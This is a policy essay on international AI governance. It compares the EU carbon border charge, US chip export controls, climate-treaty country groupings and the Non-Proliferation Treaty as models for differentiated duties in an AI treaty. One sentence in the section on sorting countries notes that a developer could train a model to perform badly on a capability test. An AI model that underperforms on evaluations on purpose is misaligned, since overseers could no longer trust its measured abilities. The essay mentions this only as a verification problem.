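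The EU's carbon border charge covers iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. A provisional deal would add 417 products made largely from these materials in 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. Companies that import less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year pay nothing, except on electricity and hydrogen. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* (2026) says this threshold should exempt about 90 per cent of importers while covering 99 per cent of the emissions.

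Importers start with the embedded emissions, which are those released in making the product and its main ingredients. They can use the foreign factory's own figures if an accredited inspector has verified them. Otherwise they use a default value, which the European Commission sets by taking average emissions in the exporting country and adding a markup. For steel, the markup is 10 per cent in 2026 and 30 per cent from 2028.

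Importers may then subtract the free allowances that a European factory would still receive for the same product. These equal a benchmark for the product multiplied by a phase-out factor. Under the law the EU passed in 2023, the factor is 97.5 per cent in 2026, 51.5 per cent in 2030 and zero from 2034. For one tonne of a product, the sum is:

certificates owed = embedded emissions − (benchmark × phase-out factor)

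charge = (certificates owed × certificate price) − carbon price already paid abroad

Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, and its price follows the auctions in the EU's carbon market. The latest price is €82.32, for the third quarter of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). Importers can start buying certificates in February 2027 and must hand over those for 2026 by the end of September, according to Dünya's *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (2026). Dünya adds that the European importer owes the money but can pass the cost back by paying its foreign supplier less.

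### The charge on one tonne of Indian steel

Hot-rolled coil is steel sheet wound into a roll, which manufacturers turn into pipes, car parts and much else. The benchmark for coil made in a blast furnace is 1.370 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025). India's default value is 4.7 tonnes. But the Indian company JSW Steel reports only 1.8 to 2 tonnes for its own coil, according to SMM's *Asian mills accelerate CBAM compliance as EU carbon costs reshape steel trade* (2026). At €82.32 per certificate, the difference is large:

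| | Emissions (tonnes) | Certificates owed in 2026 | Charge in 2026 | Charge in 2034 at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default value for India | 4.7 | 3.36 | €277 | €387 |
| Middle of JSW's range | 1.9 | 0.56 | €46 | €156 |

JSW reported its figure itself, and the calculation assumes its coil gets the full blast-furnace benchmark. But the lower charge is consistent with the €30 to €60 estimated for cleaner Asian mills in Eurometal's *CBAM default-value cost seen nearing €300/t, importers warn*. A European mill that emitted 1.9 tonnes would also have to buy about 0.56 allowances in 2026.

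Default values vary widely between countries. At the first-quarter certificate price of €75.36, the charge would be €254 a tonne for Indian coil, €148 for Algerian coil and €94 for Vietnamese coil, according to Fastmarkets' *European Commission publishes first CBAM certificate price*. An Indian mill that can't get its figures verified could therefore lose a sale to a Vietnamese mill even if their furnaces are equally clean.

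If JSW had already paid €10 in carbon tax on the tonne, the €46 charge would fall to €36. Rules from November 2026 allow deductions for carbon prices in China, India, Turkey and several other countries, but only for what companies actually pay after free allowances and refunds (SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). South Africa has taxed carbon since 2019, but its generous allowances would probably leave exporters with little to deduct.

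### The objections and the EU's reply

In 2021 the environment ministers of Brazil, South Africa, India and China jointly condemned carbon border charges as discriminatory and contrary to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). The EU puts the same price on a tonne of carbon from an Indian mill as on one from a German mill, though India has emitted far less per person than the EU and its income per head is roughly a fifteenth of the EU's. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the charge unilateral and arbitrary in 2024. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives notes that Brazil's president, Lula, strongly supports climate cooperation but has also complained about the uneven costs of the green transition.

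African objections to the EU's carbon border charge concern industrialisation. Akinwumi Adesina, then president of the African Development Bank, warned in 2023 that the charge would push Africa back into exporting raw materials, because its factories run on fossil fuels. The charge applies to steel and aluminium but not to the ore and bauxite they are made from.

The EU answers that it charges products for their carbon and gives no discount to European ones. It also lets other governments collect the money instead. If India taxed its steelmakers' carbon emissions as heavily as the EU does, Indian steel exporters would owe nothing at the border. This is a good answer to the accusation of protectionism but a weak one to the complaint about CBDR, since India would have to adopt a European carbon price to benefit fully. India accepted lighter obligations in the climate treaties, and the border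 charge takes away part of that advantage for goods sold in Europe.

### How much exporters stand to lose

The simplest estimates measure how much of a country's exports the charge covers. IISD (2026) found that it covers only 0.7 per cent of Vietnam's exports, although a fifth of the country's steel exports go to the EU. If the charge took a sixth of the value of the covered goods, the bill would be a little over 0.1 per cent of the value of all Vietnamese exports. This calculation doesn't include sales lost when customers stop buying.

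Economic models can estimate the effects of a carbon border charge by simulating how prices and trade would adjust in every country. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, used one in 2021 to estimate that a charge of $44 a tonne would reduce incomes in developing countries by $5.9 billion a year and raise them in developed countries by $2.5 billion. It also estimated that the charge would cut the leakage of emissions abroad by more than half, but world emissions by only about 0.1 per cent. These results support the EU's claim that the charge reduces leakage, but also the objection that it benefits rich countries and does little for the climate.

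A much larger figure comes from the African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics, which estimated in 2023 that Africa could lose 0.9 per cent of its GDP, or about $25 billion a year. This estimate assumes that the EU would charge €87 a tonne on every kind of import, but people often cite it as the cost of the actual charge, which covers only a few kinds.

All these models predate the final default values, which matter a lot for companies without verified figures. On the other hand, exporters can reduce their losses by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere, a practice called resource shuffling. This also reduces the climate benefit, because the dirtier mills keep producing as before.

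The EU's carbon border charge affects richer countries too. According to Dünya, the five countries that sold the EU the most covered goods by weight between 2023 and 2025 were Ukraine, Turkey, Russia, Canada and China; India was not among them.

The EU's import quotas on steel are a more immediate obstacle for Indian steelmakers than its carbon charge. S&P Global (2026) reports that they used up a quota of about 225,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil within days of its opening in April. At that quarter's certificate price, the carbon charge on the whole quota would be about €57 million using default emissions values, but under €10 million if every mill's emissions were as low as those JSW reports. Once the quota is full, it stops further imports however cleanly the steel was made. European officials openly adopted the quotas to shield EU steelmakers from a global glut, so calling them protectionist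 is hardly controversial.

### From Belém to Antalya

Developing countries took their complaint to the annual UN climate conferences. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, a group of them asked to make trade measures a regular agenda item. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said that keeping the charge was a red line, according to Hungarian Conservative's *COP30 in Belém*. As a compromise, countries agreed to hold a dialogue on trade each year from 2026 to 2028. OGN reports that this was the first time the main decision of a climate conference had mentioned trade measures.

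A year later in Antalya, Turkey, the hosts' first draft went much further. It expressed "serious concern" about unilateral trade measures and called on developed countries to end them by the end of 2027, as Infobae's *La COP31 deja pendientes definiciones clave para el comercio internacional* (2026) reports. The demand lapsed when the conference ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. The EU said it rejected the final text mainly because there was no commitment on fossil fuels. But Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the Turkish presidency who said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels, and the EU had then objected to the trade provisions. The presidency had to explain a failed summit, so its account also needs some caution.

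Article 3.5 of the UNFCCC rules out unilateral climate measures only if they are "a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction" on trade. Whether the EU charge fits that description is a question for trade law, which has used nearly the same words since 1947. *A necessary trade-off*, an Indian column on these talks in the Financial Express, overstates Article 3.5 by claiming that it rejected unilateral climate measures that restrict trade.

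### The environmental exceptions in trade law

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, a member may not treat one member's goods worse than another's or tax imports more heavily than similar domestic products. The EU charge might break both rules, since importers can owe more on Indian coil than on Vietnamese coil, and a judge could decide that all coil is similar regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making it.

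Article XX allows exceptions to these rules, two of which are relevant here. One covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The other covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, but only if the government also restricts its own producers or consumers. The article's opening paragraph forbids using any exception for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or as a disguised restriction on trade.

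A dispute about sea turtles shows how judges apply that paragraph. The United States required its own shrimp boats to fit devices that let turtles escape from the nets, and banned shrimp from countries that did not require the same. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource and that the ban served to protect them. It still ruled against the ban, because the United States had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries about four months, and had demanded essentially its own programme from everyone. The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that were equally effective, and the judges approved the revised ban in 2001.

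The EU charge has a fairly strong case by that standard. It also applies to European producers, is based on each mill's own emissions, and gives credit for carbon prices paid elsewhere. Its weakest point is the default values, which penalize clean mills in countries without accredited inspectors. Because the defaults include a mark-up, even an average mill that uses them pays for carbon it did not emit. The EU can reply that without the mark-up, every mill dirtier than average would use the default to hide its real emissions.

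Some of the rules also explicitly protect European companies. The European Commission's regulation created a separate benchmark for iron made with natural gas. Without it, imports of steel made from that iron would have owed no carbon charge, while cleaner steel made from recycled scrap would have paid one. The reasons the regulation gives include environmental integrity and the risk that European makers of scrap-based steel would lose business. Both reasons can be true, and a court would not strike down a climate measure merely because a domestic industry also favored it.

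Russia filed a WTO complaint against the EU's carbon border charge in 2025. But the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

### US chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips to China. It also restricted the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories. The department's stated reason was that China used such chips for weapons, including nuclear ones, and for surveillance that violated human rights.

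The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold versions with slower connections in China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of them, the H800. In October 2023 the department closed this gap by basing the rule mainly on computing performance.

The Trump administration dropped the wider chip rule of January 2025 and then began letting Nvidia sell some restricted chips to China in return for a payment. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chip sales in China, at first for the weakened H20. In December, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its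 H200 Export Pivot*, 2025).

The conditions on H200 exports to China took effect in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers, and the exports could not reduce the supply to Americans. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff when they arrived for testing. Bringing the chips into the country first has a legal advantage, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

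Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If all of them were H200s and the tariff applied to the full price, the government would have collected about $600 million. In November the company stopped these shipments without explanation. More advanced chips remain banned because of their possible military uses, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

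Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 too, an ordinary protectionist measure meant to get Chinese technology companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Chinese officials complain that the United States denies China chips while they keep some of those chips out themselves.

### The security exception and China's complaint

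Article XI of the GATT generally forbids members to restrict imports or exports except through duties or taxes, and an export licence that a government usually refuses is a restriction. In December 2022, China began a WTO dispute over the US chip controls by requesting consultations. The United States agreed to talk but replied that the WTO could not review matters of national security.

Its defence rests on Article XXI, under which a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in a few listed circumstances. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military, and war or another emergency in international relations. The words "it considers" suggest that each government judges for itself, as the United States maintains.

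In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that judges can decide whether an emergency exists and whether a trade measure is plausibly connected to it, but should leave most of the rest to the government. The case concerned Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, and Russia won because the conflict with Ukraine was obviously an emergency. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium from countries including Norway and Switzerland. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases.

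The chip controls would have a better chance before a panel than the steel tariffs, since armies do use advanced chips. But the government would find it awkward to explain why it treated a chip as a threat to essential security in 2025 and then allowed its export in 2026 once it received a quarter of the chip's value.

### The same tests for both measures

Trade law determines whether a measure fits an exception, which is not quite the same as whether it is protectionist. Four plainer tests show how carbon border charges differ from chip export controls, and how chip controls differ from a possible worldwide cap on AI training.

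| | EU carbon charge | US chip controls | Controls that enforced a worldwide cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the home industry too? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the target escape by meeting a standard? | Yes, with cleaner factories or a carbon price at home | Only some buyers, for older chips | Yes, by accepting the cap and inspections |
| Does the revenue return to those who pay? | No, unless their government taxes the carbon first | No | There need not be any |
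| Does the government waive it for money? | No | Yes, for some chips | No |

The carbon charge does well except on revenue. The EU has made no binding promise to return the money to the countries whose exporters bear the cost, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed to spend part of it on European producers. Sending the revenue to poorer countries as climate finance would answer much of the CBDR complaint and keep the incentive to make cleaner steel. The provisional deal of December 2026 also allows temporary exemptions if the charge seriously harms the EU's own market or if prices there keep rising. Given Europe's record on gas finance, an exporter in Mozambique might expect the EU to use these exemptions.

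The chip controls fail all four tests, but that alone doesn't make them protectionist. An arms embargo doesn't restrict the home army's weapons, and an enemy can't become eligible to buy missiles by meeting some standard, yet few people would call the embargo a trade barrier. If American officials sincerely believe that Chinese forces would use the chips, they have a reason to treat Chinese buyers differently.

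The controls also hurt Nvidia, the American company that sells the chips, whereas protectionism usually helps domestic sellers. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to under 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. The controls instead benefit American AI developers, who face weaker rivals and less competition for chips. Two of the conditions on H200 exports, the limit on China's share and the ban on reducing American supply, favoured these developers directly.

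The payments weaken the security argument most, because a tariff doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". That is largely a commercial reason, and China can fairly cite it as evidence that security was never the whole reason for the controls. Keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips two generations old may still be sensible, and the buyer checks were meant to reduce the military risk.

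### Keeping a lead or enforcing a limit

Chip export controls could also help enforce a shared limit on AI. If governments agreed to cap training compute, refusing to sell chips to countries that ignored the cap would be an obvious way to enforce it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 works like this. Its members phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and banned trade in them with countries outside the treaty. But members could exempt an outsider that met the same requirements, so the ban pressed countries to comply without permanently shutting any of them out.

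A similar rule for AI would hold American and Chinese developers to the same cap. A Chinese laboratory could buy chips for any training under the cap if it admitted inspectors, but it could not pay to avoid inspection. Kenyan companies could import as many chips as they could afford to run models in hospitals. Under the present controls, an American company may train a model of any size, but a Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips even if it promised never to exceed GPT-4.

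Chip export controls can both enforce a limit on AI and protect an American lead, as in Amodei's plan, which relies on chip limits abroad to allow a slower pace at home. Chinese officials could not tell the purpose from a licence refusal, but they could learn a good deal about it from the terms on which Washington offered to lift the controls. The controls would be enforcing a limit if Washington would sell chips to any country that accepted the cap and inspections, and protecting a lead if no promise or inspection would be enough.

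The present rules already affect countries outside the American and Chinese camps. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. A data-centre owner in Malaysia or Kenya may now have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers, even if the work those customers want to do is safe.

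## How should countries be sorted into groups with different duties?

An AI treaty that gave poorer countries lighter duties would have to say which countries qualify. It would also need a rule for graduation, meaning a country's move to heavier duties as it grows richer or more capable. Climate negotiators named their groups in 1992 without agreeing on such a rule, and they have argued about the groupings ever since.

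### The lists of 1992

The UNFCCC sorts countries by name. Annex I originally listed the 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, together with the European Economic Community and 11 countries of the former Soviet bloc. These countries promised to adopt policies to limit their emissions. Annex II listed only the OECD members and the Community, and they also had to help poorer countries with money and technology. All other countries, including China and Chad, had more general duties, such as reporting their emissions.

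Using OECD membership meant negotiators didn't have to agree on a formula, and in 1992 it was a fair guide to who was rich. But it produced odd results from the start. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) points out that Turkey, as an OECD member, owed help to developing countries. These included Saudi Arabia, where income per head was about twice as high. Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were on neither list.

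The treaty set no level of income or emissions at which a country would change groups. Article 4.2(f) required governments to review the lists by the end of 1998, but any resulting change needed the approval of the country concerned. UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*, a decision from 1997, notes that the countries it added had agreed. Governments could also amend the lists by consensus or, failing that, by a three-quarters vote, but an amendment passed by vote bound only the countries that accepted it. A majority therefore could not move South Korea to another group without its consent, which South Korea had little reason to give.

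Annex I has since grown to 42 countries and the European Union, according to the International and Comparative Law Research Center (2024). The additions are successor states of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, plus Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta and Monaco. None of them joined by passing a threshold.

Even countries that wanted to change groups found it hard. Turkey asked to leave both lists, but some governments resisted because of the precedent. After nine years, governments took Turkey off Annex II, so it no longer had to pay, but kept it on Annex I with a note about its "special circumstances". Belarus wanted a binding target. Its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, so an easy target would have left it with spare permits to sell. Governments approved a target for Belarus in 2006, but too few ratified it. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, blames such difficulties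 on onerous procedures, contentious politics and concern about the environmental effect.

### Rich countries with light duties

The lists stayed almost the same while the countries on them changed. Portugal, which is on both lists, makes a useful comparison with five countries that are on neither:

| | Income per head, 1992 | Income per head, 2024 | CO2 per head, 1992 (tonnes) | CO2 per head, 2024 (tonnes) |
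|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | $11,000 | $29,000 | 5 | 3.5 |
| South Korea | $8,000 | $36,000 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Singapore | $16,000 | $91,000 | 10–15 | 9 |
| Saudi Arabia | $8,000 | $35,000 | 15 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | $26,000 | $49,000 | 28 | 20 |
| China | $370 | $13,300 | 2.3 | 8.7 |

These GDP and fossil emissions figures are rounded, and GDP is not adjusted for inflation. Estimates of 1992 emissions for Singapore and the Gulf differ by several tonnes. Still, South Korea was once poorer than Portugal and is now richer, and it emits about three times as much per person as Portugal does. China's share of the world's fossil emissions rose from about an eighth to nearly a third.

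One way to keep the lists up to date was to tie them to OECD membership. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, and in 1997 the EU proposed that all OECD members should accept commitments. Both countries refused. Mexico rejected any link between its duties under the climate convention and its membership of another organisation. South Korea had accepted an implicit duty to do more when it joined the OECD, but kept its lighter legal status under the convention.

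Heras and Gupta (2025), in *North-south relations, responsibilities, and agendas in Earth System Governance*, defend the division between North and South against the charge that China's growth has made it obsolete. They argue that a few countries at the margin may change category, but that the average northern country still differs greatly from the average southern one, for example in access to electricity and water. That is a good reason to keep lighter duties for most of the South, but not for Singapore, and the countries at the margin now include China, the world's largest emitter.

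### Byrd–Hagel and Kyoto

The US Senate objected to the lists before anyone had negotiated a target. On 25 July 1997 it passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution 95–0, as Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* records. Senators said that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period". They also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

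The resolution was not binding, but it was a clear warning, because ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Senators wanted developing countries to commit to "limit or reduce" emissions, not to make equal cuts, so a Chinese promise to slow the growth of its emissions might have been enough. But governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the talks would add no new commitments for developing countries.

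The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 therefore set targets only for Annex I countries. For 2008 to 2012, the European Community agreed to cut its emissions by 8 per cent from their 1990 level, the United States by 7 per cent and Japan by 6 per cent. Russia could emit as much as it had in 1990, and Australia could emit 8 per cent more. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

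The varied targets made it harder to defend treating all other countries alike. Governments that had set different targets for Australia and Japan could presumably also distinguish between Singapore and Botswana. Iceland even obtained an exemption for small economies by arguing that a single factory could greatly raise its national total. Canada and the EU asked whether this would draw industry to Iceland, and the final decision in 2001 limited the exemption to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Only Iceland and Monaco said they would use it.

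The division of countries into groups was meant to make rich countries go first, but it gave several of them an excuse to stop. When governments negotiated a second round of targets, Canada, Japan and Russia refused to take part. Their reasons included the absence of the United States and the rapid growth of emissions in Brazil, China and India.

### Self-chosen pledges and the argument over who pays

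Under the Paris Agreement, every country writes its own pledge and revises it every five years. South Korea could therefore set a target without anyone having to decide whether it was a developed country, and it pledged to cut emissions by 40 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030. China and India made pledges too. The United States could join without a Senate vote because its target was not legally binding, though it has since left twice.

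The drawback is that no rule connects the Paris pledges to a fair share or to the temperature goal. Anyone could check whether Canada had met its Kyoto target, but whether a Paris pledge is good enough is a matter of political opinion. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every country fulfilled its pledges.

The old division survived in finance. The Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide finance and only encourages others to do so. It does not define "developed", so negotiators still turn to Annex II. At the 2024 conference in Baku, the EU and the United States wanted China and the Gulf states to share the cost of a new finance goal. China replied that it already gave help voluntarily, about $24.5 billion since 2016 by its own count, and would not accept a duty to do so. The final text has developed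 countries "taking the lead" towards $300 billion a year and invites developing countries to contribute if they wish. Voluntary pledges had avoided the question of graduation for emissions, but countries still had to settle who would provide the money.

Self-chosen pledges would weaken an AI agreement more than a climate agreement, because other countries could not make up for a country that chose not to limit dangerous training.

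### The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay each control by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per head a year of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In the mid-1980s, Americans used more than a kilogram each per year, while people in China used a few hundredths of a kilogram. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, with help from a fund that rich countries paid into. Rich countries first set their own deadline at 2000 and then moved it to 1996, so the gap for CFCs grew to 14 years.

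The test measured a country's use of the damaging chemicals rather than its income. A rich country that needed little refrigerant could qualify for the delay if the other members regarded it as developing, and a country could lose the delay by using too much. The rule still had gaps. It applied only until 1999, and when governments agreed in 2016 to reduce a newer family of chemicals, they put Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the group given the most time, alongside India and Pakistan. All four countries are hot and rely on air conditioning, but Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are also very rich.

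Misclassifying a country did limited harm under the Montreal Protocol because even a badly classified country had to give up CFCs by 2010. The climate convention set no such deadline, so a misclassified country could keep its lighter duties indefinitely.

A delay would suit only some AI duties. Kenya might reasonably have five extra years to set up an office that licenses large data centres, if foreign inspectors covered the gap. But a ban on training models past the danger line would have to apply to every country at once.

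### The American chip tiers of January 2025

The first large attempt to sort countries for AI was an export control. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely.
- Most other countries, including India, Kenya, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap.
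- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none.

The cap for a middle country was about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap, and companies that passed security checks could buy more. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

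The US government grouped countries by how far it trusted each government to keep chips away from China, not by need. India and Switzerland had the same cap of 50,000 H100s, or one chip for every 29,000 people in India and every 180 in Switzerland. The cap would hardly have affected Kenya, because reaching it would have cost about $1.5 billion.

Countries in the middle group objected to their placement. The rule put ten EU members in the top group and 17 in the middle, and the European Commission argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Poland's digital minister complained that his country, a NATO ally, had done nothing to deserve the restriction. India's electronics industry association warned that the rule would make it harder to plan large data centres.

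The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That same week, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced a huge AI campus that would run on American chips. The Emirates, which had promised in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, improved their position by bargaining, but few poorer countries have the money to do the same.

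### Two proposals with Chinese backing

The 2025 report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference explicitly applies CBDR to AI. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation". Leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, while people and countries affected by those models would have a right to supervise. The report cites as precedents the climate convention and the WTO, where developing countries get special treatment.

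The proposal names no countries and sets no thresholds, and its three criteria can conflict. China, for example, would have fairly light duties based on its income but very heavy ones based on its technology. The WTO is an odd model for a system in which countries take on heavier duties as they develop, because its members decide for themselves whether they count as developing countries. China still calls itself one there, though it said in September 2025 that it would seek no new special treatment.

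The same report warns that a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a global risk, which it compares to a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows. By that reasoning, countries could share the costs unequally but would all need the same limit on dangerous training.

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort developing countries more finely. They combine a country's capability, which covers infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation, with what its government wants from AI. This produces four types:

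- Development-first countries, such as Kenya and most of the African Union, want AI mainly for farming, health and schools.
- Rule-balancing countries, chiefly in South-East Asia, keep their options open with flexible regional guidelines.
- Sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, have enough money or market power to promote rules of their own.
- External-embedding countries, such as most Pacific islands, largely adopt rules that others write.

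Cai and Guan designed this typology to explain policy rather than to assign duties, and using it for a treaty would be risky. A government can change its stated aims by publishing a new strategy, so it could move itself into a group with lighter duties. They also stress that a country's type describes its position at one moment and that many countries straddle two types. China is outside the typology and serves, with the United States, as the standard that no southern country reaches. But the typology does show how little "developing country" means for AI, since that label would put Fiji and the Emirates in the same group.

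### Income, chips and models in four countries

A treaty could instead sort countries by income, by the computing power installed in them or by the tested ability of their models. The results differ a great deal:

| | World Bank income group, 2025 | Data centres, from Cai and Guan | Best general models built there |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Upper-middle | about 369 | About half a year behind the frontier |
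| United Arab Emirates | High | 57 | Further behind |
| India | Lower-middle | 296 | Further behind |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | 19 | None close to the frontier |

Income is a very poor guide to where the danger from advanced AI is. Sorting countries by income would group India with Kenya, although India has a national programme to build large models and Kenya does not. It would also give heavier duties to the United Arab Emirates than to China, which is far more able to build a dangerous system. Income is a good test of who can pay for inspections, though, and Shue and Caney would use it for that.

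Installed compute is a better basis for grouping countries, but data-centre counts are a poor measure of it. India looks almost equal to China by that count, because a hall of office servers counts the same as a building full of AI chips. Inspectors would have to count the chips and decide whose they are, since much of the new Emirati campus is meant for American companies. The Emirates could reasonably be responsible for letting inspectors in, and the United States for what its companies train there.

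The tested ability of a country's AI models is the measure closest to the danger, but it has to count only models that developers in the country trained. If it counted every model people there can run, Kenya would rank only a few months behind the frontier, because anyone in Kenya with enough chips can run a Chinese open-weight model. Even with the narrower definition, a company can keep its best model private, as OpenAI did with the unreleased model behind the attack on Hugging Face, or train it to do badly on the test.

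### How fast the groups would go out of date

National income changes slowly enough that a treaty sorting countries by income could probably go five years between reviews. China rose from the World Bank's low-income group to the lower-middle-income group in about 1999 and to the upper-middle-income group in about 2010. In 2025, its income per head was less than $300 below the high-income threshold.

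A small country's compute can grow greatly within a year or two, because a single campus can hold so many chips. The 200-megawatt first phase of the Emirati project could hold roughly 140,000 H100s, enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 in about four days. A country with nothing to inspect when it signed could therefore become important to inspect before the first five-year review.

Of the possible criteria for sorting countries, AI ability changes fastest. A single release can erase a lead of five or six months, so a ranking of countries by their best model might be wrong by the time diplomats agree on it. More efficient training also raises what everyone can do. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a developer with a thousandth of the compute used to train today's best models could match them in less than seven years without buying more chips.

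### Rules for automatic graduation

The UN already graduates countries from its list of the least developed. It reviews the list every three years, based on income, health and education, and economic vulnerability. A country normally has to meet the criteria for leaving at two reviews in a row and then gets about three years to prepare, so leaving takes at least six years. That pace is fair to a country about to lose trade preferences, but it may be too slow for an agreement on AI, because the compute needed for a given AI capability could halve nine times in six years, to about a five-hundredth of what it was.

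An AI treaty would need a quicker way to move countries between groups, one that did not depend on the consent of the country concerned. Governments would have to write the threshold into the treaty and let an independent body with access to chip sales records and data centres measure which countries had crossed it. Those countries would move up automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it, which reverses the climate convention's rule. The threshold would have to fall as training got cheaper, so poorer countries would want some notice, because a ministry with two AI specialists could struggle to meet a sudden new duty.

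A simpler method is to attach some duties to data centres and developers instead of countries. Every site with more than a set number of AI chips would have to admit inspectors, whatever country it was in. Kenya would have almost nothing to do until somebody built such a site there, and would then have the same duty for it as Virginia has for its own sites. Nobody would need to decide whether Kenya was still a developing country. Developers would also have one less reason to move a training run to a country with lighter duties. They might split their chips among many small sites to stay under the threshold, so inspectors would have to add up each owner's chips across all sites.

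Countries would still have to pay the bill, and national income is a good enough basis for dividing it among them. If contributions were based on each year's national income, as contributions to the UN's regular budget largely are, with a lag of a few years, China and the United Arab Emirates would pay more as they grew richer without changing groups. China's share of that budget rose from about 1 per cent in 2000 to 20 per cent in 2025. China accepted those increases while refusing any duty to pay climate finance, perhaps because it can pay under a formula that applies to every country and still call itself a developing country.

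## Is nuclear nonproliferation a better model than climate policy?

The climate treaties give poorer countries lighter duties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also sorts countries into groups, but it favours five powerful states, which may keep nuclear weapons while all other members are barred from having them. Several plans for stopping dangerous AI still borrow from it, because governments designed it for a danger that a single country could create.

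### The bargain of 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Those five promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and all other members promised not to make or acquire any.

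The other members got two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that can supply equipment and knowledge should do so, taking the needs of developing regions into account. Article IV goes further than the Declaration on the Right to Development, which names no technology. Under Article VI, members must negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and does not specify how many weapons the five must give up.

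Members also benefit from one another's promises. Argentina has less need of a bomb if it can be sure that Brazil isn't building one.

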